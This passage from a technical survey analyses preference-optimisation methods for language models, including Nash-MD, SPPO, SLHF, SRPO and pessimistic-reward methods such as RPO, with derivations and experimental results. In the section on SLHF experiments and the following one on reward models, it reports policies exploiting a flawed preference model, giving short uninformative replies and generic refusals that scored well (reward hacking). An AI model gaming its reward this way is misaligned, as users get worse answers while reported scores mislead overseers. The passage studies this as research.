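One way to solve the fixed-point equation is to guess a policy, calculate each answer's win rate against it, put the win rates into the formula to get the next guess, and repeat. This can fail when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and the reference is uniform. A small error in the guess shrinks only if τ is above about 0.096. At τ = 0.01, each round multiplies the error by almost ten, until the policy jumps from one answer to the next without settling.

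Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, takes smaller steps and plays against an opponent that stays closer to the reference. In round t, with a step size η, it computes

πmix(y) ∝ πt(y)^(1−ητ) πref(y)^(ητ),

πt+1(y) ∝ πmix(y) exp(η p(y ≻ πmix)).

After T rounds, the KL divergence of the latest policy from the equilibrium is provably at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Many older algorithms guarantee convergence only for an average of all past policies, which would require storing many language models. But the bound is loose when the penalty τ is small. At τ = 0.01, it takes about 800,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence below 0.1, and each round uses exact win rates.

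These steps can't be carried out exactly for text. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that there are too many possible answers to compute the mixture policy exactly. Munos and colleagues therefore approximate this policy, sample answers from both policies and use a learned preference model's output as a reward.

Later methods drop the mixture and compare the current policy with itself. The simplest runs IPO on pairs of answers sampled from the current policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that the solution is then the Nash equilibrium, which follows from IPO's formula because μ is now π itself. Each gradient step treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it resembles supervised learning, but the data change as the policy does.

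*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which uses reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers, a preference model compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. One policy can play both roles because the equilibrium is symmetric. Pásztor and colleagues note that SPO's effectiveness on tasks at the scale of large language models is still unexplored.

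A different method with nearly the same name, SPPO, comes from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). In each round it freezes the current policy πt and multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η p(y ≻ πt)), up to normalisation. Because πt is frozen, the target is known, and *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) writes the round as a squared regression. With the normaliser replaced by a constant, the loss is

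E[ ( log(π(y)/πt(y)) − η (p(y ≻ πt) − 1/2) )² ], with y drawn from πt.

The constant 1/2 is reasonable for small η because a policy beats itself half the time on average. But the regression needs win rates, so SPPO has to generate several answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant, describes labelling these answers with an off-the-shelf model such as PairRM.

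*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), or DNO, is also designed to reach the equilibrium through repeated rounds. According to *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), DNO first computes each answer's win rate against the current policy and then maximises a likelihood-based objective. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) avoids computing win rates by sampling pairs from the current policy and using only labels for which answer is better, much as IPO does with pairs from μ. INPO therefore needs less from the judge than SPPO or DNO, but it still needs new pairs and labels in every round.

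All these methods turn the game into easier problems only by fixing the opponent for one round or one gradient step. They also depend on a judge that stays accurate as the policy changes. *RSPO* (2025) warns that after many rounds SPPO can drift far from its starting model, where a small judge such as the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM may be wrong. RSPO limits this drift by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

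### Does changing the opponent help?

Munos and colleagues trained policies to write TL;DR summaries against different opponents, then compared them using Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One policy trained against the fixed starting model, another against itself, and several against mixtures of the two. The best of the policies trained against mixtures beat the self-play policy 59% of the time and the policy with the fixed opponent 84% of the time.

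The 84% is probably an overestimate of the opponent's effect. The policy trained against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time, but the best mixture beat it 98% of the time. Apart from the effect of its KL penalty, the first policy should have done at least as well as the mixture, because it was trained to beat that model. Imperfect training or a mismatch between the two judges may therefore explain part of the gap. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and don't claim it shows that one method is better.

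Ye and colleagues tested fresh data more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model either offline, using IPO on a fixed set of pairs, or online, using three rounds of self-play IPO and retraining the preference model on all the data each round. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, the online model won 17.7% of comparisons and the offline model won 9.4%. But the online model also got more labels, since each round compared several new answers per prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of more data.

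### SLHF is SRPO with the sign reversed

Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF) is Pásztor and colleagues' version of the generator–reviser game, with the generator as Leader and the reviser as Follower. Write βg for the generator's penalty weight and βr for the reviser's. The Leader maximises and the Follower minimises

f(π, π†) = E[ p(y ≻ y') + βr KL(π†‖πref | y) − βg KL(π‖πref) ],

with y ∼ π and y' ∼ π†(·|y). Since p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y), this equals

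f(π, π†) = 1 − E[ p(y' ≻ y) − βr KL(π†‖πref | y) + βg KL(π‖πref) ].

If both weights equal β, the expectation in the second line is SRPO's objective. Maximising f is then the same as minimising that objective, so the two games have the same solution. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the value of the game is 0.507 in SRPO's version and 0.493 in SLHF's.

Pásztor and colleagues don't mention or cite SRPO in their ICLR 2026 paper, although Choi and colleagues had posted the first preprint on it in 2024. They also don't discuss turning the game into a regression.

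Such a regression exists even when the weights differ. The reviser's best response now satisfies

p(y' ≻ y) = βr b*(y'|y) + βr log Z(y),

where b*(y'|y) is the reviser's log-ratio as before, and Z(y) is the reference's average of exp(p(y' ≻ y)/βr). A draft costs the generator βr log Z(y), but the generator pays βg for leaving its own reference. The KL-penalised solution with this cost gives

βg a*(y) = −βr log Z(y) − βg log C,

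where C normalises the generator's probabilities. Use this equation to replace βr log Z(y) in the first one:

p(y' ≻ y) = βr b*(y'|y) − βg a*(y) − βg log C.

Writing the same equation with the answers exchanged and subtracting it removes C:

2p(y' ≻ y) − 1 = βr [ b*(y'|y) − b*(y|y') ] + βg [ a*(y') − a*(y) ].

This is SRPO's joint identity with separate weights on the reviser's and generator's terms. In the earlier check with y' = y0 and y = y1, both weights were 1, and the reviser's terms contributed 0.657 and the generator's 0.323. Halving βg doubles the generator's gap in log-ratios to 0.646, so its contribution stays at 0.323 and the sum is still 0.98.

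The reviser-only identity stays the same except that βr replaces β. A developer can therefore train SLHF on fixed pairs with SRPO's two squared losses, under the same conditions on coverage and the network. Separate weights could be useful if, for example, the reviser should be free to make large changes while the generator stays close to its reference.

### Why train the same game online?

Pásztor and colleagues start from a different assumption about the available feedback. They assume that a developer can ask for the preference between any two answers, either from a model fitted to human choices or from a language model acting as judge. They then solve the game with an algorithm called StackelbergGDA, short for gradient descent–ascent:

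1. Sample a prompt, and have the Leader write an answer.
2. Show the Follower this answer with the instruction to improve it, and have it write another.
3. Ask the preference model to compare the two answers.
4. Update the Leader to be preferred more often and the Follower to make the Leader preferred less often.

The method has two timescales because the Follower takes larger steps than the Leader, five times larger in the main experiment. These larger steps are meant to keep the Follower close to its best response while the Leader changes slowly. In practice, both players are one network with different prompts, as in SRPO, and the larger step is a larger weight on the Follower's part of the loss.

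If every probability is adjustable, f is concave in the Leader's policy and convex in the Follower's, and known results guarantee that the average of the policies over training converges to the solution. Pásztor and colleagues have no such guarantee for the final policy, and the guarantee for the average does not carry over to a neural network's weights.

The practical loss printed in the paper also has mistakes in its KL penalties. It uses the probability ratio between the trained policy and the reference where the gradient requires the logarithm of that ratio, and the Follower's penalty has the wrong sign, so it rewards moving away from the reference. Ratios for whole answers can be extremely large, so the experiments would hardly have worked with this loss, and the actual code presumably differs.

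The online method gets feedback on the answers that the two policies currently write. If training moves the Follower towards a type of revision that the original dataset lacks, the preference model can still evaluate it, whereas offline SRPO has no recorded preferences for it. But the preference model is usually trained on a fixed dataset too, so poor coverage can still cause errors in its judgments. Online training also has to generate two answers per prompt at every step and keep the two players balanced. Offline SRPO learns directly from the recorded preferences, so it needs no preference model and generates no text during training, but it can't get new feedback to correct a mistaken extrapolation.

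A developer could combine the two. SRPO's identities hold for every pair of answers, so the squared losses would also work on fresh drafts and revisions labelled by a preference model. In theory, changing where the answers come from would not change the game's solution, whereas it does change IPO's. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Pásztor and colleagues test this combination.

### A cycle under simultaneous and sequential play

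Pásztor and colleagues illustrate the difference between Nash learning and SLHF with three groups of raters. A share α1 ranks the answers A, B, C, a share α2 ranks them B, C, A, and a share α3 ranks them C, A, B. If every share is below one half, different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Without KL penalties, the Nash policy writes A with probability 1 − 2α3, B with probability 1 − 2α1 and C with probability 1 − 2α2. With the earlier shares of α1 = 40%, α2 = 35% and α3 = 25%, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%, so the Nash probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Against this mixture, A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.5. B and C also win exactly half the time, so an opponent can't gain by favouring any answer.

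In SLHF, the Follower always picks the answer that beats the Leader's. The Leader therefore writes A, like SRPO's generator in the earlier example, because A loses only 60% of the time. The Nash mixture would lose 65.5% of the time on average. In the simultaneous game, the Nash mixture does better than A, because a player who always writes A loses 60% of the time to an opponent who always writes C, while no opponent beats the Nash mixture more than half the time.

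With penalties and a uniform reference, the two solutions are closer:

| Penalty weight | Nash policy (A, B, C) | SLHF Leader or SRPO generator (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.51, 0.21, 0.28 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |

Pásztor and colleagues argue that a deterministic Leader is better where consistency matters. However, its output can change abruptly when the mix of raters changes slightly. When the three groups of raters have shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, the Leader always outputs A, while the Nash policy outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. If one percentage point moves from the first group to the second, the Leader always outputs B, and the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues criticise reward-based methods for the same kind of jump.

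The Follower offers another possible advantage when a user can reject an answer and ask for a new one. Suppose there are three equal groups and the user's favourite answer is A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower revises each rejected answer, the chances are 67% in two tries and 100% in three, because each revision moves to the next answer in the cycle. Much of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, since a Nash policy that never repeated a rejected answer would have the same chances. If one answer beats all others, an unpenalised Follower that reaches it will keep giving it, even if this user dislikes it.

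Cycles were common in Pásztor and colleagues' main experiment. They fitted a separate reward model to each of five attributes in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and defined the preference for one answer over another as the share of attributes on which it scored higher. Among 20 answers to each validation prompt, they found a cycle for 57% of the prompts. People's preferences may be cyclic less often than this, because three of the five reward models picked the better answer only 59–61% of the time and some cycles may come from their errors.

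### The SLHF experiments

Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on HelpSteer2 prompts with StackelbergGDA, Nash-MD and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises the average reward. The Leader and the Nash-MD policy each beat the untrained model about 73% of the time, and they split their direct comparisons evenly. The Follower beat the Leader's answer in 60.5% of comparisons and the Nash-MD policy's in 59%.

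Extra computation alone doesn't explain the Follower's gain, although its answers take a second generation. When the Nash-MD policy revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of the time. The trained Follower also improved answers from models it hadn't trained with, beating the Nash-MD policy's drafts 60% of the time. But one revision gave nearly all the benefit. When the best answer was taken on each attribute, the method beat the untrained model with the same number of samples 74% of the time with one answer, 77% with two and 76.5% with five.

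SLHF's results were less favourable with larger models. When Pásztor and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Leader beat the Nash-MD policy only 38% of the time, and the Follower beat it 51% of the time. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 36% and 49%. At these sizes, two generations from SLHF were about as good as one from Nash-MD. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the players or longer training could help the Leader.

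Some of the high scores also came from exploiting the preference model. The RLOO policy converged on a generic refusal to discuss politics, which makes it a weak baseline. With equal weights on the two players, StackelbergGDA trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to give short, uninformative replies asking for more details. The preference model preferred these replies to the untrained model's answers 85% of the time, the highest score in that comparison of weights. Sampling fresh answers didn't prevent this, because the same flawed preference model scored them.

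For a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project, with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score corrects for GPT-4's bias towards longer answers, and IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | IFEval |
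|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.83 | 14.26 | 67.46 |
| SLHF Leader | 35.04 | 25.59 | 71.71 |
| SLHF Follower | 44.57 | 34.47 | 61.92 |
| Tulu 3 DPO model | 33.37 | 40.15 | 75.23 |

The evaluation here used a different judge from training, so the Follower's gain of 9.5 points over the Leader is stronger evidence than the results on HelpSteer2. However, the revisions were worse at following instructions. Most of this loss was present before training, since the starting model's IFEval score already fell from 67.46 to 59.89 when it acted as the Follower. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt caused this drop.

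Pásztor and colleagues also say that SLHF achieves substantially higher AlpacaEval win rates than the DPO model, which was trained from the same starting model and prompts. This is true of the Follower's length-controlled score, but the Leader is ahead by less than two points, and the DPO model has the best uncorrected win rate of the four. The DPO model also learned from answers and feedback by stronger models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. A more informative test, which their experiments don't include, would train SRPO's regression and StackelbergGDA from the same model with the same preference data, since both are designed to reach the same solution when the penalty weights are equal.

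## What changes when the opponent is a reward model?

StackelbergGDA's short, uninformative replies scored well because the preference model overrated them. A learned reward is most likely to contain such errors where the data have few votes. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the estimated reward of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average, and a policy trained to maximise the estimated reward will favour that answer. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking. A KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its reference, but it also holds back good changes.

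Several methods therefore use a different adversary, a reward model that must fit the recorded votes but otherwise rates the policy as low as possible. Fitting the votes prevents it from lowering the rating much where votes are plentiful. But where there are no votes, a low reward fits the data as well as a high one, so the policy gains nothing from writing answers that nobody has judged. Ye and colleagues apply the same pessimism to preference models.

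### From the game to DPO plus a supervised term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reduce one such game to a supervised loss. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. For one prompt, the game is

max over π, min over r of η [ E_π r(y) − E_base r(y) − β KL(π‖πref) ] + L(r),

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) ].

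L(r) is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to votes, so it penalizes the adversary for contradicting the data. The weight η > 0 sets how much the adversary gains from a low rating of the policy. E_base averages over a fixed baseline policy. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how likely the votes are, so without the baseline, the adversary could lower its rating of the policy just by subtracting a constant from all rewards.

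As written, the policy moves first and the reward model responds to it. Liu and colleagues exchange the order, so that the policy responds to a fixed reward model r. The policy then faces the KL-penalised problem behind DPO, whose solution is π_r(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z_r, with value β log Z_r. Only the reward model is left to choose:

min over r of η [ β log Z_r − E_base r(y) ] + L(r).

The last step writes the reward in terms of its best policy, r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z_r. In the bracket, the two log Z_r terms cancel, leaving −β E_base log(π_r(y)/πref(y)). In L(r), they cancel as they do in DPO, and L(r) becomes DPO's loss. Dropping a constant that depends only on the reference gives

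L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) − ηβ E_base[ log π(y) ].

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on answers from the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred answers as the baseline in their experiments, so the term raises the probability of y⁺. It needs almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes log π(y⁺). They note that two other methods also add a supervised term during preference training. Their contribution is an argument that the term acts as a pessimistic adversary.

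### When is it safe to exchange max and min?

Exchanging the order cannot lower the value of the game, because the policy is then chosen with the reward model already known. The two values are equal if the payoff is concave in the policy and convex in the reward model, and if the set of allowed reward models is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Concavity holds because expected reward is linear in the policy and the KL penalty is convex. Convexity holds because L(r) is convex in r and the other terms are linear in r.

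However, convexity also requires that the set of reward models contain suitable mixtures of its members. Liu and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption. For any two reward models and any weights, the set must contain a single model whose payoff under every policy is no higher than the weighted average of the two models' payoffs. Linear reward models satisfy this because their weighted averages are also linear.

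Without this assumption, the resulting policy can depend on which player moves first. Suppose no votes compare answers A and B, the baseline and the reference are uniform, and only two reward models are allowed. One gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. If the policy moves first, its best choice is to write each answer half the time. If the reward model moves first, the policy's best response at β = 0.1 is to write the favoured answer more than 99.99% of the time, although nothing in the data favours it. Allowing a third model that gives both answers 0.5 would restore the even split.

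The policy found after the exchange must also solve the original game, which equal values alone don't ensure. The KL penalty guarantees it by giving each reward model only one best policy, so every solution of the original game must be the best policy for the reward model found after the exchange.

Language models probably don't satisfy the assumption exactly. Averaging two rewards corresponds to taking the normalised geometric mean of their policies, and a fixed-size network that can represent each policy separately can't generally represent that mean. The loss is still usable without the assumption, but the theorem no longer guarantees that minimising it solves the pessimistic game.

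SRPO needs no such assumption, because the reviser's best response doesn't depend on the generator's policy. The worst reward model usually does. In the example with A and B, it is the one that underrates whichever answer the policy is more likely to give. Liu and colleagues have to change the order of play so that the player with a closed-form best response moves second, whereas that player already moves second in SRPO.

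### What the supervised term does

Liu and colleagues illustrate the supervised term with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, which prefers *a* to *b*. Any policy that never writes *b* but sometimes writes *a* minimizes DPO's loss, even if it writes *c*, the worst answer, half the time. The supervised term also rewards a high probability of *a*, so with it the only solution is to write *a* every time.

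The adversary's role is easier to see when the rewards are bounded. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The vote pushes a's reward up to 1 and b's down to 0, but it doesn't determine c's. If c also gets 1, the best policy produces c 18% of the time. The adversary instead gives c a reward of 0, which reduces c's probability to less than 0.0001.

The example depends on the rater choosing a over b. With those true rewards, a rater would choose b 38% of the time. After such a vote, RPO would write b every time and get a reward of 0.5, below the reference's average of 0.675. RPO's pessimism applies to answers the rater hasn't judged, so it doesn't correct a misleading vote between a and b.

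The supervised term also addresses a known side effect of DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops further. Adjusting β changes how strongly each pair counts but not the direction in which it pushes the policy. The supervised term adds a push towards making the preferred answer more likely.

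For the game with its original order, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's expected true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. Under the exchange assumption, the same holds for the policy that minimises the RPO loss. The data need to cover only the comparison policy and the baseline. Such limited coverage is provably insufficient for general preferences, but RPO assumes Bradley–Terry. The bound is loose because it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. At R = 5, this factor is about 22,000.

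In the theorem, η and β both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the supervised term's weight ηβ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This makes sense because more votes leave less uncertainty to guard against. If the weight stays fixed, the term keeps pulling the policy towards whatever the baseline writes most often, even with unlimited data. In the skewed three-answer dataset from earlier, that is y1, the worst answer.

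### How much does the term help in practice?

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO and with RPO, keeping all other settings the same. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used UltraFeedback, and the other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a 7,000-pair mixture of public datasets. They set η to 0.005 after comparing values on held-out prompts. GPT-4 graded the answers for both benchmarks in the table. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates in percent.

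| Starting model | Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 7.278 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Mistral | RPO | 7.381 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.688 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.916 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO is ahead in every column, but on AlpacaEval 2 the Gemma models differ by less than 0.2 points, too little to matter. In direct comparisons on prompts like those used in training, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points, and neither result alone rules out an even split.

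The preferred answers also kept a much higher probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of less overoptimisation. But the supervised term directly maximises that probability, so it would rise even if the pessimistic argument were wrong. A better test would compare how far each policy's estimated reward exceeds its true quality on answers unlike those in the data.

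### Methods that keep an adversary during training

Three other methods also set a policy against a pessimistic reward, but they update the reward repeatedly instead of removing it before training. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPAC for language models. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) proposes APPO and tests it on simulated robots. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) proposes PbPO, which collects new votes as it trains. Their data needs differ as follows.

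| Method | Adversary during training | New answers or actions sampled from the policy | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | None | No | No |
| SPAC | Implicit in each policy update | One answer per prompt in each round | No |
| APPO | A value function | Only on states already recorded | No |
| PbPO | A separate reward model | Whole answers in every episode | Yes |

#### SPAC

SPAC works in rounds. In round t, the critic f is the reward model that minimises the current policy's average reward, minus the average reward of answers from the dataset, plus λ times the usual loss on the votes. The policy then moves towards answers that the critic rates highly:

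πt+1(y) ∝ πt(y) exp(f(y)/γ),

where a larger γ means a smaller step. Rearranging this as in DPO gives f(y) = γ log(πt+1(y)/πt(y)) plus a constant. Substituting it into the critic's problem combines the two steps, and the next policy is the one that minimises

E[ γ log(π(y)/πt(y)) − γ log(π(y')/πt(y')) ] + λ L_DPO(π).

Here y is a fresh answer from πt, y' is a recorded answer from the dataset, and the DPO loss uses πt as its reference and γ in place of β. The first part lowers the probability of the model's own answers and raises that of the recorded ones, so it resembles RPO's supervised term plus a penalty on fresh answers. As λ grows, a single round approaches DPO. At λ = 0, SPAC becomes SPIN, which imitates recorded answers by contrasting them with the model's own.

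SPAC doesn't need to exchange max and min, because each critic responds to a known policy. In the example with answers A and B, whenever the policy leaned too far towards one answer, the worst critic would favour the other, and the average policy over many rounds would stay close to even. Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for this average, a uniform mixture of the policies from all T rounds. Its shortfall from the best policy has terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, and a term that shrinks as 1/√T. The guarantee again assumes Bradley–Terry, and it requires the data to cover only the best policy.

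The experiments depart from the theorem by evaluating the latest policy instead of the mixture. They also use only three rounds, which leaves the 1/√T term at 58% of its one-round size. The theorem requires a very large λ, but that makes training unstable, so Ji and colleagues set λ to 1 and pass the first part of the loss through a log-sigmoid, which stops it from falling without limit.

The SPAC experiments started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model as Liu and colleagues and also trained on UltraFeedback. On the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which measure knowledge and reasoning, the starting model averaged 60.10 and DPO averaged 61.95. SPAC averaged 63.05, 64.35 and 64.47 after its first, second and third rounds. SPIN peaked at 62.68 after one round and fell to 60.57 after three. About three quarters of SPAC's final lead over DPO comes from two tests, TruthfulQA and the maths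 test GSM8K. Each method ran with one random seed, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RPO's supervised term, since SPAC also trains on fresh answers and averages over both preferred and rejected answers for y'.

#### APPO

APPO handles trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. Kang and Oh first fit a reward model to votes on pairs of trajectories. The adversary then chooses a second reward model that lowers the current policy's expected total reward relative to that of the policy that collected the data. A penalty discourages it from departing from the fitted model. For each pair of trajectories, each model gives a difference in reward, and the penalty is the average absolute gap between the two models' differences. Computing this penalty needs no votes, so APPO can also use unlabelled trajectories.

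Earlier methods with similar guarantees searched a confidence set, which contains every reward model that fits the votes nearly as well as the best one. That search is intractable for neural networks. APPO replaces the set's hard limit with its penalty, and trains a value function, which predicts future reward, in place of the reward. This lets APPO evaluate a policy from recorded trajectories without running the policy. Kang and Oh prove that APPO gets close to the best policy if the data cover that policy's trajectories. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labelled pairs and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories.

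APPO was tested with 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs on eight Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer. MR, a useful baseline, uses the same reward model but trains the policy with a standard offline algorithm. APPO's average rank among five methods was slightly better than MR's, 2.1 against 2.3. Averaged over all tasks and both dataset sizes, APPO succeeded 55% of the time and MR 50%.

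This lead comes entirely from two button-pressing tasks, where APPO averaged 60% and MR 5%. On the other six, MR averaged 65% and APPO 53%. In one sweeping task with 1,000 labels, MR succeeded 88% of the time and APPO 17%. The results therefore support Kang and Oh's claim that APPO performs comparably to existing methods, but they don't show that the adversary generally improves performance.

#### PbPO

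PbPO's theoretical version keeps the confidence set. In each episode, the policy maximises its lead over the previous episode's policy under the least favourable reward model in the set. A second policy, the enhancer, looks for answers whose comparison with the previous policy's answers would reduce uncertainty most. GPT-4 labels the new pairs, which are then used to shrink the set. Jia describes the worst-case step as a form of exploration, but on its own it makes the policy more cautious, and the enhancer contributes more new information.

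If the reward is linear in d known features, Jia proves that the total shortfall over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to d√K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the reward range. The practical version replaces the confidence set with a penalty on poor fit and alternates gradient steps between the policy and the reward model, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

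With LLaMA2-7B, PbPO averaged 57.6% on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks after 300 episodes, using a reward model that scores each token. DPO on a fixed dataset averaged 49.7%, and a version of DPO that also collected new pairs averaged 50.8%. With Qwen2-7B, the figures were 72.4%, 65.9% and 67.2%. The most relevant test removes only the adversary, by fitting the reward model first and then training the policy on it. This version ended well below full PbPO on all four benchmarks Jia plots. Because both versions of PbPO collect new votes, this is better evidence for the adversary than the comparison with DPO, but it doesn't show how the adversary would do on a fixed dataset.

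### What does each adversary protect against?

A reward-model adversary protects against errors in the estimated reward where votes are scarce. As votes accumulate, the adversary can lower the reward less, and with unlimited data and a fading supervised weight, RPO approaches DPO. RPO then has the same weakness as DPO when Bradley–Terry fails, and would still rank y0 first on the skewed three-answer data.

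A reviser instead protects against answers that do well on average but lose clearly to some other answer. This protection remains with unlimited data, and at small β it leads SRPO's generator to y2. But a reviser doesn't guard against scarce votes, because SRPO's loss treats the recorded vote shares as the true preferences. Neither adversary helps when raters consistently favour the wrong answers, because both rely on the raters' votes.

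Treating the preference probabilities as uncertain could in principle combine the two kinds of protection. Ye and colleagues' pessimistic method does something similar for the Nash game. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to implement that method efficiently, and they suggest extending their reduction to general preferences as future work.

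## What happens when the loss is trained in a large language model?

Choi and colleagues trained one language model with SRPO to summarise Reddit posts and another to answer general requests. Cohere later used the loss to train Command A, a released model with 111 billion parameters. SRPO does well in these tests, but much of its advantage seems to come from teaching a model to revise, which doesn't require the game.

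### One network with two prompts

Choi and colleagues use a single network as both generator and reviser, and change only the prompt. For a Reddit post, the generator's prompt contains the subreddit, the title and the post, and a request for a precise and concise summary. The reviser's prompt adds a field for the draft. To revise again, the program replaces the draft with the latest revision, so the prompt contains only one earlier summary at a time.

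The reviser learns from drafts recorded in the preference dataset, but in use it revises the model's own drafts. After a few revisions, these may be better than most of the drafts it learned from. The loss gives no direct feedback on how it revises them, so repeated revision depends on the network generalising from other writers' drafts to its own.

### What a training step costs

SRPO needs six log-ratios for each pair, four of which are computed with a draft in the prompt. Each log-ratio uses one sequence probability from the trained model and one from the reference model, so SRPO computes twelve probabilities per pair, compared with four for DPO.

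The reviser's inputs are also longer because they include a draft. With a prompt of P tokens and answers of A tokens, and ignoring the few extra words in the reviser's template, the trained model processes

2(P + A) tokens per pair for DPO, and 2(P + A) + 4(P + 2A) = 6P + 10A for SRPO.

For a 400-token post with 40-token summaries, the token counts are 880 and 2,800, a ratio of about 3.2. For a 100-token chat prompt with 400-token answers, they are 1,000 and 4,600. The ratio is always between 3 and 5, and it approaches 5 as answers get longer.

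The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its six values for each pair once and store them. For a dataset of 93,000 pairs, those 558,000 numbers take up about two megabytes. If a training pass takes three times as much computation as a scoring pass, storing the values saves about a fifth of the computation over five passes through the data. The two reviser prompts for a pair are also identical up to the draft, so a program could process that part once for both. The generator's prompt can't share this processing because its template differs from the reviser's in the first sentence.

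Revision also requires extra compute when the model is in use. An answer with five revisions takes six rounds of generation, and the model has to process the draft as well as the prompt in every round after the first.

### The summarisation experiment

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the human-written TL;DR summaries. The fine-tuned model served as the reference and as the starting point for SRPO, IPO and DPO. They then made five passes over the 93,000 TL;DR preference pairs, about 3,600 updates with 128 pairs each. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. Switching these matrices off restores the reference model, so training doesn't need a second copy of the network.

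In the tests, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the human one for each of 1,024 TL;DR posts and 1,024 BBC news articles. The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries, or possibly from XL-Sum, a later collection. The dataset link in the paper leads to XL-Sum, and the prompt includes a title field, which fits XL-Sum better.

On the news articles, SRPO's win rate rose from roughly 86% without revision to about 90% after five revisions. Choi and colleagues give its lead over DPO in percentage points:

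| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over DPO | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

More than two thirds of the 15-point lead highlighted in the abstract was there before any revision, and the five revisions added the other 4.7 points. The initial lead and the gain from revising may need different explanations.

SRPO's lead over DPO without revision is hard to attribute to the game, because the two methods also differed in loss, learning rate and schedule. Choi and colleagues took DPO's settings from Rafailov and colleagues' work instead of tuning them for this test. IPO is a closer comparison, since it also has a squared loss and used the same β of 0.01. SRPO beat IPO too, but Choi and colleagues describe its margin over DPO as larger.

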